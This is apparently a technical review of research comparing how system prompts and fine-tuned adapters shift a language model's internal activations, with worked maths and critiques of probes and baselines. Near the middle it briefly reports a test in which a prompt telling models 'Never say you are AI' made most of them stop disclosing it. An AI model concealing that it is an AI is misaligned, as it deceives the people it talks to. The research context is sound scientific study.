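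If the right soft-prompt vectors can make even a random network compute a function, then finding vectors that bring out a behaviour doesn't show that the model had any structure for it. A sufficiently flexible prompt acts as a program that the model runs, so the behaviour may come from the prompt instead.

### Limits on written prompts

Constitutions and system prompts are made of real tokens, which are far more restrictive than soft tokens. Petrov and colleagues show this by counting. If the vocabulary has V tokens, and the prompt, question and answer are one token each, there are V possible prompts but V^V ways of assigning answers to questions. With V = 3, there are three prompts for 27 assignments, so no prompt can produce most of them, whatever the model's weights. Given suitable weights, a single soft token can produce any of them.

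*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves related limits for longer prompts. If prompt length can grow only polynomially with answer length, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to solve every task to a given accuracy. Even deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known or expected.

The prompt's length also matters. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt much shorter than the task will probably not help a model that fails without it, while a much longer one will probably make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The one-layer formula gives some intuition for the second result, since as α approaches 1, o′ approaches v and the question's influence disappears. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task's length avoid both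 problems.

Another theoretical paper, *Ask, and it shall be given*, proves that there is a finite transformer that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. But that transformer is built for the purpose, so the result shows what a transformer could be designed to do and is very little evidence about what a 150-word constitution does to Qwen3.5-4B.

### Why a prompt can't always hold two possibilities open

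Even if a model is a mixture of characters, as the first view holds, a prompt and a training run aren't interchangeable. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out when a prompt can replace training for an ideal predictor that updates by Bayes' rule. A prompt can make one task from pre-training nearly certain, but it can't add a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in pre-training. It also often can't keep the predictor at a chosen mixture of tasks, because a long prompt tends to make a single task nearly certain.

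Their experiments used coin flips, for which the ideal predictions are easy to calculate. They trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). They then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors reached optimal performance. No prompt of six real flips did as well, which isn't surprising, since no six flips make the ideal prediction 0.2. The closest are one head and five tails, which give 0.25, and six tails, which give 0.125.

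The other target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance. Each sequence came from one of the coins, and the network wasn't told which. Prompting failed on this target, even with soft prompts, while training the weights could succeed.

With this pair of coins, the correct probability of heads is 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten heads in a row. Without a prompt, an ideal predictor from pre-training gives 0.67 and 0.92. A prompt of two heads and two tails improves the second figure to 0.81 but lowers the first to 0.57. A prompt with more heads than tails can bring both figures close to the correct values, but then the predictions are badly off for sequences that open with tails. No prompt fixes all of these errors because a prompt can only add to the count of heads and tails. The mixture needs a different rule for updating, which requires changing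 the weights.

By analogy, training might produce a model that is insecure in half its conversations and confident in the other half, without switching partway through a conversation. No string of flips could make a coin predictor do the equivalent. A system prompt can, however, tell a language model to pick one of two characters at random, though the model may not do so reliably. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that with large models it is hard to tell which tasks are new, because nobody knows exactly what distribution the model learned from.

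### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

Several groups have argued the reverse, that reading a prompt amounts to a temporary change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact version. Suppose that, without the prompt, attention passes the vector a to the feedforward block, and that the prompt adds δ to it. By the formula for one prompt token, δ = o′ − o = α(v − o). The block starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. We want a change ΔW that has the same effect as adding δ:

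W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a

Cancelling Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is:

ΔW = Wδaᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, as required, because aᵀa = |a|². ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA adapter can have.

For example, let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). The prompt changes the layer's input from a to a + δ = (1, 1), so the layer computes W(1, 1) = (3, 1). The weight edit keeps the input a and adds ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]], whose first column is Wδ = (2, 1). The edited matrix is W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]], and multiplying it by a also gives (3, 1).

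If ΔW stays the same but the input changes to (0, 1), with the prompt still adding δ = (0, 1), the prompted layer computes W(0, 2) = (4, 2). The edited layer gives (2, 1), the same as the original weights give with no prompt, because the new input is at right angles to a and ΔW has no effect on any such input.

Each input therefore needs its own ΔW. A full transformer needs a separate change for every token at every layer, plus a vector added to the output because of the residual stream. Dherin and colleagues proved that with these changes the model's output is exactly the same as with the prompt, and confirmed it in a ten-layer transformer to about one part in a million. But fine-tuning makes one change and keeps it for every input, so the equivalence doesn't make prompting a kind of fine-tuning. They call this a fundamental distinction.

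As a prompt gets longer, ΔW changes with each new token. Dherin and colleagues also show that this sequence of changes can be written as gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks. But they note that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way if one is free to choose the loss, so the result is only weak evidence that prompting works like training.

Their experiment is more informative. The researchers gave a transformer trained on simple regression problems a growing list of input–output pairs and computed the ΔW at each length. Separately, they fine-tuned the feedforward weights on the same pairs. Both methods reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes stayed closely aligned. This supports the first view, though in a narrow setting. The model had been trained to learn from this kind of list, and each pair includes the correct answer, whereas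 a paragraph telling a model to doubt itself contains no such pairs.

### One weight change for many questions

A single ΔW can still approximate a prompt's effect on many inputs. Dherin and colleagues calculated the exact change for each of up to 100 queries, then fitted a single matrix, which they call a "thought patch", to all of them by least squares. In a one-layer transformer on regression problems, a patch fitted to a few queries worked well on those queries but poorly on others. Using more queries narrowed this gap and brought the patched output closer to the prompted output on new queries.

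In the two-number example, a patch can match the prompt exactly on some inputs and still be wrong on others. To match the prompt on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the change to W must be [[2, 2], [1, 1]]. On the input (1, 1), the prompted layer gives W(1, 2) = (5, 2), but the patched layer gives (7, 3). Because δ is the same for every input, the right correction is to add the constant vector Wδ = (2, 1) to every output, and no change to the matrix can do that. In a real model, δ varies with the token, and the best correction will probably combine a constant vector with a term that depends on the input.

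### Context distillation

Context distillation is a training method built on the same aim. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The model acts as its own teacher. It answers a set of questions with the constitution c in its prompt, and a copy then learns to give the same probabilities without it. In the notation used for P and A, training adjusts the new weights W′ to minimise:

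mean over q of KL( p(reply | W, c, q) ‖ p(reply | W′, ∅, q) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when they are identical.

The persona-curvature adapters were trained by a method similar to context distillation, except that the teacher was a different model. Using a different teacher can cause a difference in content, which context distillation mostly removes. If P and A still pointed in different directions after a successful distillation, it would be very unlikely that this was because the two versions of the model had learned different characters.

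Successful distillation would prove that a single set of weights can reproduce the prompted behaviour on the questions tested without the constitution in the prompt. The distilled model might still arrive at its replies differently from the prompted model, because the loss depends only on the output. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two activations, which start at (1, 1). The prompt changes them to (3, 1), and distillation changes them to (1, 3). Both outputs are 4, so the loss is zero, even though the two changes are at right angles.

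A researcher could add a penalty that forces the activations to match as well. If that worked, it would show that weights alone can put the model in the prompted state. But because the penalty required the match, the result wouldn't be evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does the same. A better test of ordinary fine-tuning is to distil on outputs only and then measure the activations.

A failed distillation would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that no fixed weight change can replace the prompt, or that the training used too few questions, too small an adapter or a poor learning rate. Even after a very good distillation, the two versions differ in how they can quote the prompt's instructions. The prompted model can copy them from its context, but the distilled model can recite them only if it has learned them. Other behavioural differences, such as how consistently each version behaves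 under pressure, need separate tests.

### Worked examples and fine-tuning inside larger models

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared prompting and fine-tuning inside full-size models. The study used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which are now older models, from 2023 and 2024. Its prompts contained worked examples (few-shot prompting) instead of a description of a character.

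The task was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered 9,181 questions with no examples in the prompt and with up to five. The researchers also fine-tuned each model with LoRA until it was about as accurate without examples as the original was with five. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and looked for clusters, which are regions where the activations for many questions lie close together.

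In the first half of the network, the worked examples made the model group questions by subject. On a scale where 0 means no relation between clusters and subjects and 1 means a perfect match, Llama 3 8B rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. At the layer with the best match, 75 of its 77 clusters had more than 80% of their questions from one subject. With five examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.72 and Mistral scored 0.63. The fine-tuned models had fewer clusters in these layers, and those clusters mixed subjects together.

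In the second half of the network, activations grouped more sharply by answer after fine-tuning than with prompting, with questions whose answer was A in one place and those whose answer was B in another. With both methods, the organisation of the activations changed abruptly around the middle of the network. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the model solves the same problem in different ways.

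This is the best evidence for the second view from models of realistic size, but it has a possible flaw. The worked examples came from a pool with five per subject. If each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual for this test, then all the history questions, for example, followed nearly the same text. That shared text could produce clusters by subject even if the model learned nothing about the subject from it.

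Doimo's study measured clusters, which describe where questions lie relative to one another, whereas P and A are averages over all the questions. A prompt and an adapter could move the average in the same direction and still arrange the questions differently around it, so the result is compatible with either a high or a low cosine between P and A.

### Instructions, examples and other kinds of context

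If instructions and worked examples act differently inside a model, a finding about one may not apply to the other. The instruction "Give the capital of each country" and a list of examples beginning "France: Paris" ask for the same task and should lead to the same answers. Dherin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers extracted a vector from a model reading worked examples, added it to a run without any, and got the model to do the task. If an instruction produced the same vector through the same attention heads, instructions and examples would share a task representation. Equal accuracy wouldn't establish this, just as it doesn't establish that prompting and fine-tuning work the same way inside a model.

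Studies also differ on what the examples in a prompt contribute. Dherin and colleagues cite one in which replacing the examples' answers with random ones did little harm, suggesting that the examples only identified a task the model could already do. They also cite a later one in which larger models did learn from altered answers. A large model may therefore learn something from examples that an instruction naming only the task wouldn't supply.

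More recent work finds differences even among prompts. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how sharply the path of the residual stream turned from token to token in Gemma 2 27B. In one task, the researchers placed 36 common words on a grid that the model never saw and gave the model long sequences made by stepping between neighbouring words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model got better at predicting which words were neighbours, and the path through its middle layers became straighter. Across five context lengths, straightness had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words.

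In few-shot tasks, by contrast, the path straightened consistently only in the parts that repeated a template, such as the question-and-answer layout, and straightness didn't track whether the model could solve the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of context. They didn't compare prompts with fine-tuning, and a correlation doesn't show that the straighter path causes the better predictions. But if they are right, prompting has no single mechanism to compare with training, and we may learn little about what a constitution does from results with worked examples.

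## The case that prompt comparisons mostly measure the prompt

Prompts with different text almost always produce different activations, whether they describe insecurity or gardening. A sceptic can therefore accept all the measurements from a prompt experiment and still doubt that they reveal anything about how the model represents a trait. On this third view, the change in activations mostly reflects the prompt's words, its length, the fact that it is an instruction, and the reply it produces.

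In the persona-curvature project, two halves of the question set gave nearly the same prompt shifts. A paragraph about gardening would probably also have a similar effect on both halves, so this agreement doesn't rule out that the shifts mostly measure the prompt.

When researchers compare prompting with training, the objection can also explain either a low or a high cosine between P and A, unless the experiment controls for each possible cause. The adapter runs have no constitution in the prompt, so any effect of the constitution's own words is in P but not in A. This tends to lower the cosine, making prompting and training look more different than they are. The model's replies tend to raise it, because an insecure prompt and an insecure adapter may both make the model write apologies, and processing an apology produces similar activations whatever caused it.

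### Reading the prompt's words

A probe trained to identify a prompt from the model's activations may succeed by picking up traces of the prompt's vocabulary. *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2026), a project from a research cohort at the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, gave Google's Gemma 2 9B six system prompts with different corporate identities and collected replies to 129 questions under each. A probe on the activations distinguished the identities no better than a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts. The author concluded that the probe's accuracy was a surface artefact at every layer and token position.

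Despite the tie, Gemma may still have had an internal representation of its corporate identity. If word counts already identify the prompt almost perfectly, a probe can hardly do better, even if the model represents much more than the words. But then the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of such a representation. The project's final post, which also draws on a phase with fine-tuning, reports internal representations that it describes as genuine but not a cause of the model's behaviour. Researchers can test a fine-tuned model without any identity in the prompt, which removes this source of leakage.

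A text-only baseline like this one takes little compute, but it has to be strong. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that use single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, short sequences of characters, or just the length of the prompt. The character classifier did best, so the study used it as the baseline. The study also trained the probes and text classifiers on 450 prompts from one collection and tested them on 2,474 from others, where the same words may not help predict the label.

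How well a word-based baseline performs depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers using only words and word pairs scored 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The score is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Such texts can be recognised by their slurs and stock phrases. Word counts did less well on sentiment, where "not bad" is praise. Performance also depended on the amount of training data. The toxicity baseline scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500, so a probe can look impressive simply because its baseline had too little data.

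### Paraphrases and scrambled prompts

Another safeguard is to test the probe on wording it wasn't trained on. Suppose a researcher runs 134 constitutions with 64 questions each and splits the 8,576 results at random into training and test sets. Nearly every constitution will appear in both sets, so the probe can succeed by recognising a constitution's wording. If the researcher instead writes five paraphrases of each constitution, trains on four and tests on the fifth, the probe can't succeed by memorising sentences. However, paraphrases of an insecure constitution may all contain "reassurance" or "worth", so the paraphrases need to differ in vocabulary as well as in sentences.

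Researchers can also test prompts that keep some properties of the original and remove others. A neutral text of the same length measures the effect of any system prompt of that length. A scrambled version keeps the words but destroys most of the meaning. If the scrambled constitution produces the same shift as the original, the words are enough to explain the shift, whatever their order. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the meaning matters, because the model may be responding to the strangeness of scrambled text. Scrambling also doesn't remove meaning completely, since a model might recover the topic from a scramble of "cannot fully trust your own worth".

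*Models differ in identity propensities* studies which descriptions of themselves models prefer, using several such controls. One is a paraphrase, which should get the same rating as the original if the model responds to meaning. Another contains logical contradictions, a third replaces most of the philosophical content with rules and formatting guidelines, and a fourth describes a professional role at matched length. The study used ratings, but the same prompts would also work for comparing activations.

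A comparison between prompting and training needs a control adapter as well as a control prompt. *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* uses a neutral constitution alongside ones describing a detached and an attached attitude to self-preservation, each both as a system prompt and to produce training data. An adapter trained on the neutral data shows how far training on ordinary replies moves the activations, just as a neutral prompt shows the effect of adding ordinary text.

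Choosing a middle layer may reduce the influence of a prompt's wording without removing it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recover a token's identity from its activations at each layer. The probes did worst around the middle of the network, but their performance didn't fall steadily with depth. The paper also warns that wording can still influence activations where a linear probe can't easily recover the token, so the drop isn't enough to show that the model has replaced words with meanings by then. A probe that decodes a prompt's category at every layer could therefore be using traces of the prompt's vocabulary throughout.

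### Mentioning a concept without asking for it

A prompt can also activate a concept just by mentioning it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another condition, the prompt told the model not to think about aquariums. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the written sentence and a vector for the word, using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

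In all the models, the representation of "aquariums" was above the baseline when the prompt included an instruction to think about aquariums, and stronger than when the instruction was not to think about them. But in most models it was above the baseline in both conditions. The simplest explanation is that the word was in the prompt. If researchers had only compared the "think" condition with a prompt that never mentioned aquariums, they would have attributed this part of the effect to the instruction to think.

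Lindsey also checked whether positive or negative wording near the word could explain the gap. As controls, Lindsey told the model that aquariums do or don't exist, or that the user often or rarely thinks about them, with the statement about the user placed either before or after the writing task. A fourth control promised the model a reward or a punishment if the *user* thought about aquariums. In Claude Opus 4.1, the gap between positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent under these controls. It was about as large as in the original experiment when the prompt promised to reward the model for thinking about the word.

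So mentioning a concept has an effect, and a request has an additional one. The same controls would also work for a constitution. A prompt could say that the user's sister constantly seeks reassurance, or that psychologists study people who do. If these prompts produced most of the shift that the insecure prompt produces, the shift would have little to do with the model adopting the trait.

Persona vectors already have part of this control, because researchers usually name the trait in both of the instructions they contrast, so much of the effect of naming it cancels. In the prompt shift P, that effect doesn't cancel, because the baseline has no system prompt.

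### What the model writes under each prompt

A shift averaged over the model's own replies also depends on how those replies are worded. The original model would probably show part of the shift seen with the insecure prompt if it read the same apologies without a system prompt.

Researchers can remove this effect with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed reply token by token instead of letting it write its own. Let r be a fixed reply to question q. The shift is then:

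P_forced = mean over q of h(W, c, q, r) − mean over q of h(W, ∅, q, r)

Here h is the average activation over the tokens of r, and only the system prompt differs between the two terms.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this control in *The Granularity Axis*, a study of social roles. They described 75 roles at five levels: individuals (such as a worried parent), groups, organisations, institutions, and nations and international actors (such as the president of the World Bank). Each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, giving 90,000 replies per model. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of the two lowest levels from the mean of the two highest to get an axis of social scale.

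In Qwen3-8B, this axis had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction along which the roles varied most, and the roles' positions on the axis had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their levels. But the roles also write about different subjects, such as inflation for a central banker and dinner for a worried parent, so the axis might only reflect subject matter.

Qin and colleagues therefore gave the model up to 256 tokens of the same reply, written without a role, under each of the 75 roles. When they rebuilt the axis from these activations, the rank correlation was still 0.93 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the order of the roles doesn't depend on the wording of each role's own replies.

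This doesn't mean that the effect was equally large throughout the text. In another experiment, the researchers used matched descriptions in eight areas, such as housing and healthcare, and varied the emotion and formality the prompt asked for. They then calculated how much of the variation along the axis came from scale, after accounting for the area, emotion and formality:

partial R² = (error without scale − error with scale) / error without scale

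In Qwen, including scale reduced the error by 93.7% at the last token of the role description but by only 3.6% over the fixed reply. The difference was smaller in Llama, where the reductions were 74.3% and 15.3%.

Scale can explain a tiny share of the variation and still put the averages in nearly perfect order, because averaging hides the variation between individual measurements. Suppose the five levels have average positions of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and individual measurements vary around them with a standard deviation of 7. Scale then accounts for about 4% of the variation, yet averages over several hundred measurements will almost always be in the right order. A study that reports only that order can make a weak effect look strong.

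Asking Qwen for formal, policy-style language also moved activations along the axis during the fixed reply, about as far as going up two levels of scale. The reply was the same in both conditions, so the prompt must have caused the shift. The axis measures style as well as scale, which is hard to avoid given the wording of the original prompts. Three of the five prompt templates named the role's level, and many role descriptions contained phrases such as "affecting billions". The order did hold with the two templates that left out the level.

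### The limits of fixed replies

Teacher forcing can remove too much of a prompt's effect. A fixed neutral reply is out of character for a model prompted to sound insecure, and reading it may pull the model back towards its ordinary behaviour. In normal use, an early apology makes later ones more likely. This feedback is part of how a prompt works, so a researcher studying real conversations shouldn't discard it.

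Running the model with and without the prompt, on both a neutral reply and an insecure one, would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the reply's wording. Suppose, compared with a neutral reply and no prompt, the insecure reply alone moves activations 3 units in some direction, the prompt alone moves them 1 unit, and both together move them 4. An average over freely written insecure replies would give 4, but 3 of those units would come from the wording of the reply. Repeating the four runs with an adapter in place of the prompt would show whether P and A resemble each other beyond the text they produce.

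The direction can also change from one token position to another. In Qwen, the scale axis from the last token of the role description had a cosine of 0.160 with the axis averaged over the model's own replies, an angle of about 81 degrees. Yet both axes put the roles in nearly the same order. A low cosine between a prompt shift and a training shift could therefore come from measuring them at different positions, and two studies can rank roles similarly without having found the same direction.

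Building an axis from labelled groups and then finding the groups in order along it is also somewhat circular. Qin and colleagues shuffled the level labels 20,000 times and rebuilt the axis each time. About 13% of the shuffles in Qwen, and 7% in Llama, gave a rank correlation at least as strong as the real labels did. With 75 roles and thousands of dimensions, even random groups are easy to separate. Only about one shuffle in a thousand produced an axis that aligned with the main direction of variation as closely as the real one did, so that alignment is better evidence than the order of the groups.

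### The shift common to every prompt

Every constitution produces some of the same change, and this shared shift can make unrelated prompts look alike. The persona-curvature constitutions, for example, all include an instruction to adopt a character and end with the same paragraph.

Suppose three trait prompts produce shifts of (4, 1, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, −1, −1). The first two have a dot product of 16 and each has length √17, so their cosine is 16/17, or about 0.94. The mean of the three shifts is (4, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The first two now have a cosine of 0, so their original similarity came entirely from the shift that all three prompts share. A researcher who looked only at the original cosine might mistake that shared shift for evidence that the two traits are nearly the same inside the model.

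Subtracting the mean can also create patterns. The third shift had a cosine of 0.86 with each of the others, and after the subtraction it has a cosine of −0.71 with each. It would be easy to conclude that the third trait is the opposite of the first two, but some negative cosines were inevitable. If r_1 to r_n are the shifts after subtracting their mean, they must add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

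0 = sum over i of |r_i|² + sum over i ≠ j of r_i · r_j

The first sum is positive, so the second must be negative. If all the r_i have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1). That is −0.5 with three prompts and −0.25 with five, but only about −0.008 with 134. Researchers with few prompts should estimate the shared shift from a separate set, or compare their cosines with the value that centring alone would produce.

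Whether to remove the shared shift depends on the question. Removing it reverses the conclusion of the persona-curvature comparison, so the choice needs a reason. A researcher testing whether a prompt matches the adapter for its own trait should subtract the mean over prompts from P and the mean over adapters from A. But the shared shift can also be worth studying. For role prompts, it is Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis with the sign reversed, so it may represent leaving the Assistant character, which all the roles have in common.

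Researchers can also handle a common component by removing a specific axis instead of subtracting a mean. Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant Axis from their role vectors, and the roles' order by social scale barely changed. The scale result therefore measures more than each role's distance from the default Assistant.

### Role-play and following a perceived request

Even a shift specific to insecurity may only reflect the model representing that someone wants it to act insecure. A participant in a psychology experiment could similarly guess what the experimenter hopes to find and behave accordingly. *Personascope*, a project on how deeply models adopt personas, points out that superficial personas are easy to induce. Short system prompts, biographical examples, narrow fine-tuning and steering can all produce similar-looking output, and a model told to be Voldemort will confidently introduce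 itself as Voldemort.

A small instruction can also change behaviour a great deal without describing a character. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how often models disclosed that they were AI. When testers added "Never say you are AI" to the system prompt, every model's disclosure rate fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%. The models may simply have been following the rule, so even a large change in behaviour is poor evidence that a prompt has changed how a model represents itself.

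Lindsey's results fit the compliance explanation quite well. The gap was clear when the prompt included an instruction to think about a word or a reward for doing so, and in both cases the model could infer what was wanted. The gap mostly disappeared when the prompt was merely about the word.

A researcher could test for compliance by bringing out the trait without asking for it. For example, the conversation could contain several insecure replies, or a biography from which the model has to infer the character. The researcher could also put conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, then check whether a probe tracks the instruction the model followed or the one it didn't follow. This would separate the presence of an instruction from its effect on behaviour, though the researcher would still have to control for the style of the reply.

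A supporter of the first view can reasonably answer that if the ordinary Assistant is itself a character that training selected, role-play is the process that prompts and training share, not a contaminant. The comparison with an adapter partly tests this, because the adapter runs contain no request to act insecure. If P matched A only after researchers removed the effect of being asked to play any role, that effect would be something prompting adds. If the match depended on that effect, training might have reproduced part of the role-playing state.

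### Baselines that contain a prompt

The condition written ∅, in which the user supplies no system prompt, may still contain one. Chat models receive messages through a template, a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and some templates insert a default system prompt when the user leaves it out. Qwen2.5's default, for example, describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud.

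In that case, a constitution usually replaces the default prompt. Let d be the effect of the default prompt and k the effect of the constitution, each measured from an empty baseline. The experiment measures P = k − d. The same −d appears for every constitution, so it becomes part of the shared shift. The default prompt is present both with and without the adapter, so its effect mostly cancels out of A. This difference alone could make prompts resemble one another and differ from adapters.

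Researchers with access to the weights can inspect the exact tokens the model receives and use both an empty prompt and an explicit neutral one as baselines. Users of commercial services may not have these options. *Some models don't identify with their official name* queried 102 models without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. It left out another 25 because every available provider added a hidden system prompt.

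### Editing one concept at a time

A whole constitution differs from an empty prompt in dozens of ways. A small edit to the constitution leaves the length, the format, the request to play a character and most of the words the same, so the effects of these largely cancel when the two versions are compared.

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed a systematic way to make such edits. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept. In a prompt about a man and his son, replacing "man" with "woman" also changes "his son" to "her son", because the edit applies to the concept and not only the word.

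One language model identifies the concepts in a prompt, proposes edits and applies them. The target model answers the edited prompt, and an automatic rater judges whether the answer meets a goal, such as keeping under 50 words or getting a maths problem wrong. A language model then uses many scored edits to write a list of which strategies tend to work and which don't. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution, but it describes how to edit prompts, not what character a model should have.

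The lists revealed differences between models. Adding irrelevant variables to simple equations could make GPT-5 fail, but generally didn't affect Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini. With up to four edits per problem, unguided edits made GPT-5 answer 13% of problems incorrectly, compared with 62% for edits guided by the list. Using a list increased the edits' success rate by an average of 186% across all tasks and models.

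The researchers changed the prompt and measured the response, so these are causal results about behaviour. But the method uses only prompts and outputs. If two edits both make GPT-5 fail, one may have distracted it from the relevant variables while the other made the arithmetic harder. An edit with no effect on the score may still have changed the activations a lot. Kalibhat and colleagues also assume that the automatic rater is reliable, and they acknowledge that an apparent weakness in a model could be a weakness in the rater. The written strategies don't fully explain even behaviour. A language model using the final lists predicted success or failure with 67% to 78% accuracy on a balanced set of maths edits, where guessing would be right half the time.

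Researchers could learn more about a model's internals from the editing step if they also recorded activations. They could change "someone who cannot fully trust your own worth" to "someone who can fully trust your own worth" and measure the difference between the activation shifts the two versions produce. Because this edit also changes a word, they would need to compare it with one that changes a word but keeps the meaning, such as "cannot" to "can't". If the first edit moved the activations much further than the second on the same fixed replies, the change in wording alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating the test with other phrasings would show whether the movement depends on the concept or on one particular sentence.

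### What a well-controlled comparison supports

Suppose a study uses several paraphrases of each constitution and matched texts that only mention the trait. It measures every condition at the same token positions on the same fixed replies, and estimates the shared shift from separate prompts. If a new paraphrase of the insecure constitution moves activations in the direction found with the others, and further than the matched texts do, the researchers can conclude that the model responds to the meaning of the description. A paragraph about gardening would also shift activations but would fail this test. This result would hold only while the description is in the prompt, and it wouldn't show that the model uses the direction to produce insecure behaviour.

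Adding adapters allows a harder test of the sceptic's position. For each of 134 prompts, the researchers could check whether the most similar training shift belongs to the same trait. By chance, this would happen about once in 134 attempts. A high success rate couldn't come from a probe detecting the constitution, because the adapter runs don't contain it. If the replies were fixed and the shared shifts removed, it couldn't come from the replies' wording or from an effect common to all traits either. Prompting and training would then share something specific to each trait.

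That common part might still be shallow. The residual stream carries information about the likely next word, even when the researcher supplies a different one. An insecure prompt and an insecure adapter could therefore match because both make "sorry" more likely. Measuring activations over the question's tokens, before the reply starts, would reduce this risk, though those activations can already carry information about the coming reply.

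## The same traits prompted and trained in one model

The persona-curvature wiki compares the shift caused by a prompt for each of 134 traits with the shifts caused by adapters trained for those traits. For 43 traits, the closest match to the prompt's shift came from the adapter for the same trait, compared with about one expected by chance. Few experiments compare P and A so directly, but the evidence has other weaknesses.

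Persona-curvature is one individual's unreviewed project. The persona-curvature wiki's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026) is a draft with placeholders for experiments that were still running, and no finished post or paper seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The project has also needed several corrections. According to *Behaviour*, a page on its public site Personality in weight space, an audit found that the steering experiments had applied half the stated dose. That error doesn't affect the activation measurements, but a different error reversed a headline result about them.

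### Distance and direction

The main results come from layer 16 and average over the replies to the 64 questions. The adapters moved the activations about as far as the constitutions did, with a median ratio of |A| to |P| of 1.01. The directions matched less well, with a mean cosine of 0.60 between A and P for the same trait, an angle of about 53 degrees. Along its prompt's direction, the median adapter moved the activations 62% as far as the prompt did. At a cosine of 0.60, about 64% of A's squared length is perpendicular to P.

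The adapter shifts measured on two halves of the question set had a cosine of 0.96 with each other, and so did the prompt shifts. Noise from the choice of questions therefore can't explain the mismatch.

Different traits also had a mean cosine of 0.34, because all the prompts and adapters produce partly the same change. Only the gap between 0.34 and the 0.60 for matching traits is therefore evidence about particular traits. On average, the matching trait ranked fifth out of 134, and at layer 24 it came first for 68 traits instead of 43. A perfect score is unlikely because the list contains near-synonyms such as anxious, nervous, fearful and fretful.

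The project also tested whether the adapters use the same set of directions as the prompts, even if they combine them differently. It found the directions along which the 134 prompt shifts vary most, then measured how much of the variation among the adapter shifts lies within them. The top five directions contained 41% of it and the top 40 contained 64%. Random sets of five and 40 directions contained 0.2% and 1.5%. The project drew only one random set of each size, but k random directions in 2,560 dimensions should contain k/2,560 of the variation on average, which gives nearly the same figures.

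Random directions are a weak baseline, though. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even two unrelated sets of shifts could overlap well above 1.5%. A fairer comparison would use the top directions from 134 prompts about unrelated subjects, such as gardening and cookery. For now, the results fit the milder version of the first view. Prompts and training use many of the same directions in different proportions, and some of training's effect lies outside the prompts' main directions.

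### How the traits lie relative to one another

Two sets of shifts can also agree more loosely, by placing the same traits close together and the same traits far apart. For each of the 8,911 pairs among 134 traits, the project calculated the cosine between the two prompt shifts after removing the shared shift. It did the same for the adapter shifts and for the changes the adapters make to the weights, then correlated the three sets of cosines.

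The adapter shifts had a correlation of 0.87 with the weight changes and 0.78 with the prompt shifts. This order held at every layer, so the adapters resemble one another in activations more as they do in weights than as the corresponding prompts do. That isn't surprising, since the weight changes cause the adapter shifts. It is more surprising that the prompts, which change no weights, had a correlation of 0.74 with the weight changes. (Another of the project's analyses, which prepared the weight data differently, gives 0.71.)

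Arrangements can agree in this way without sharing directions, just as two maps can show the same distances between towns when one of them is upside down. The project retrained 40 of its adapters from a different random starting point. The new weight changes were nearly at right angles to the old ones, with a cosine of about 0.02, yet the arrangements of the two sets had a correlation of 0.997. The cosine of 0.60 between P and A is a stronger kind of evidence, because both vectors belong to the same residual stream.

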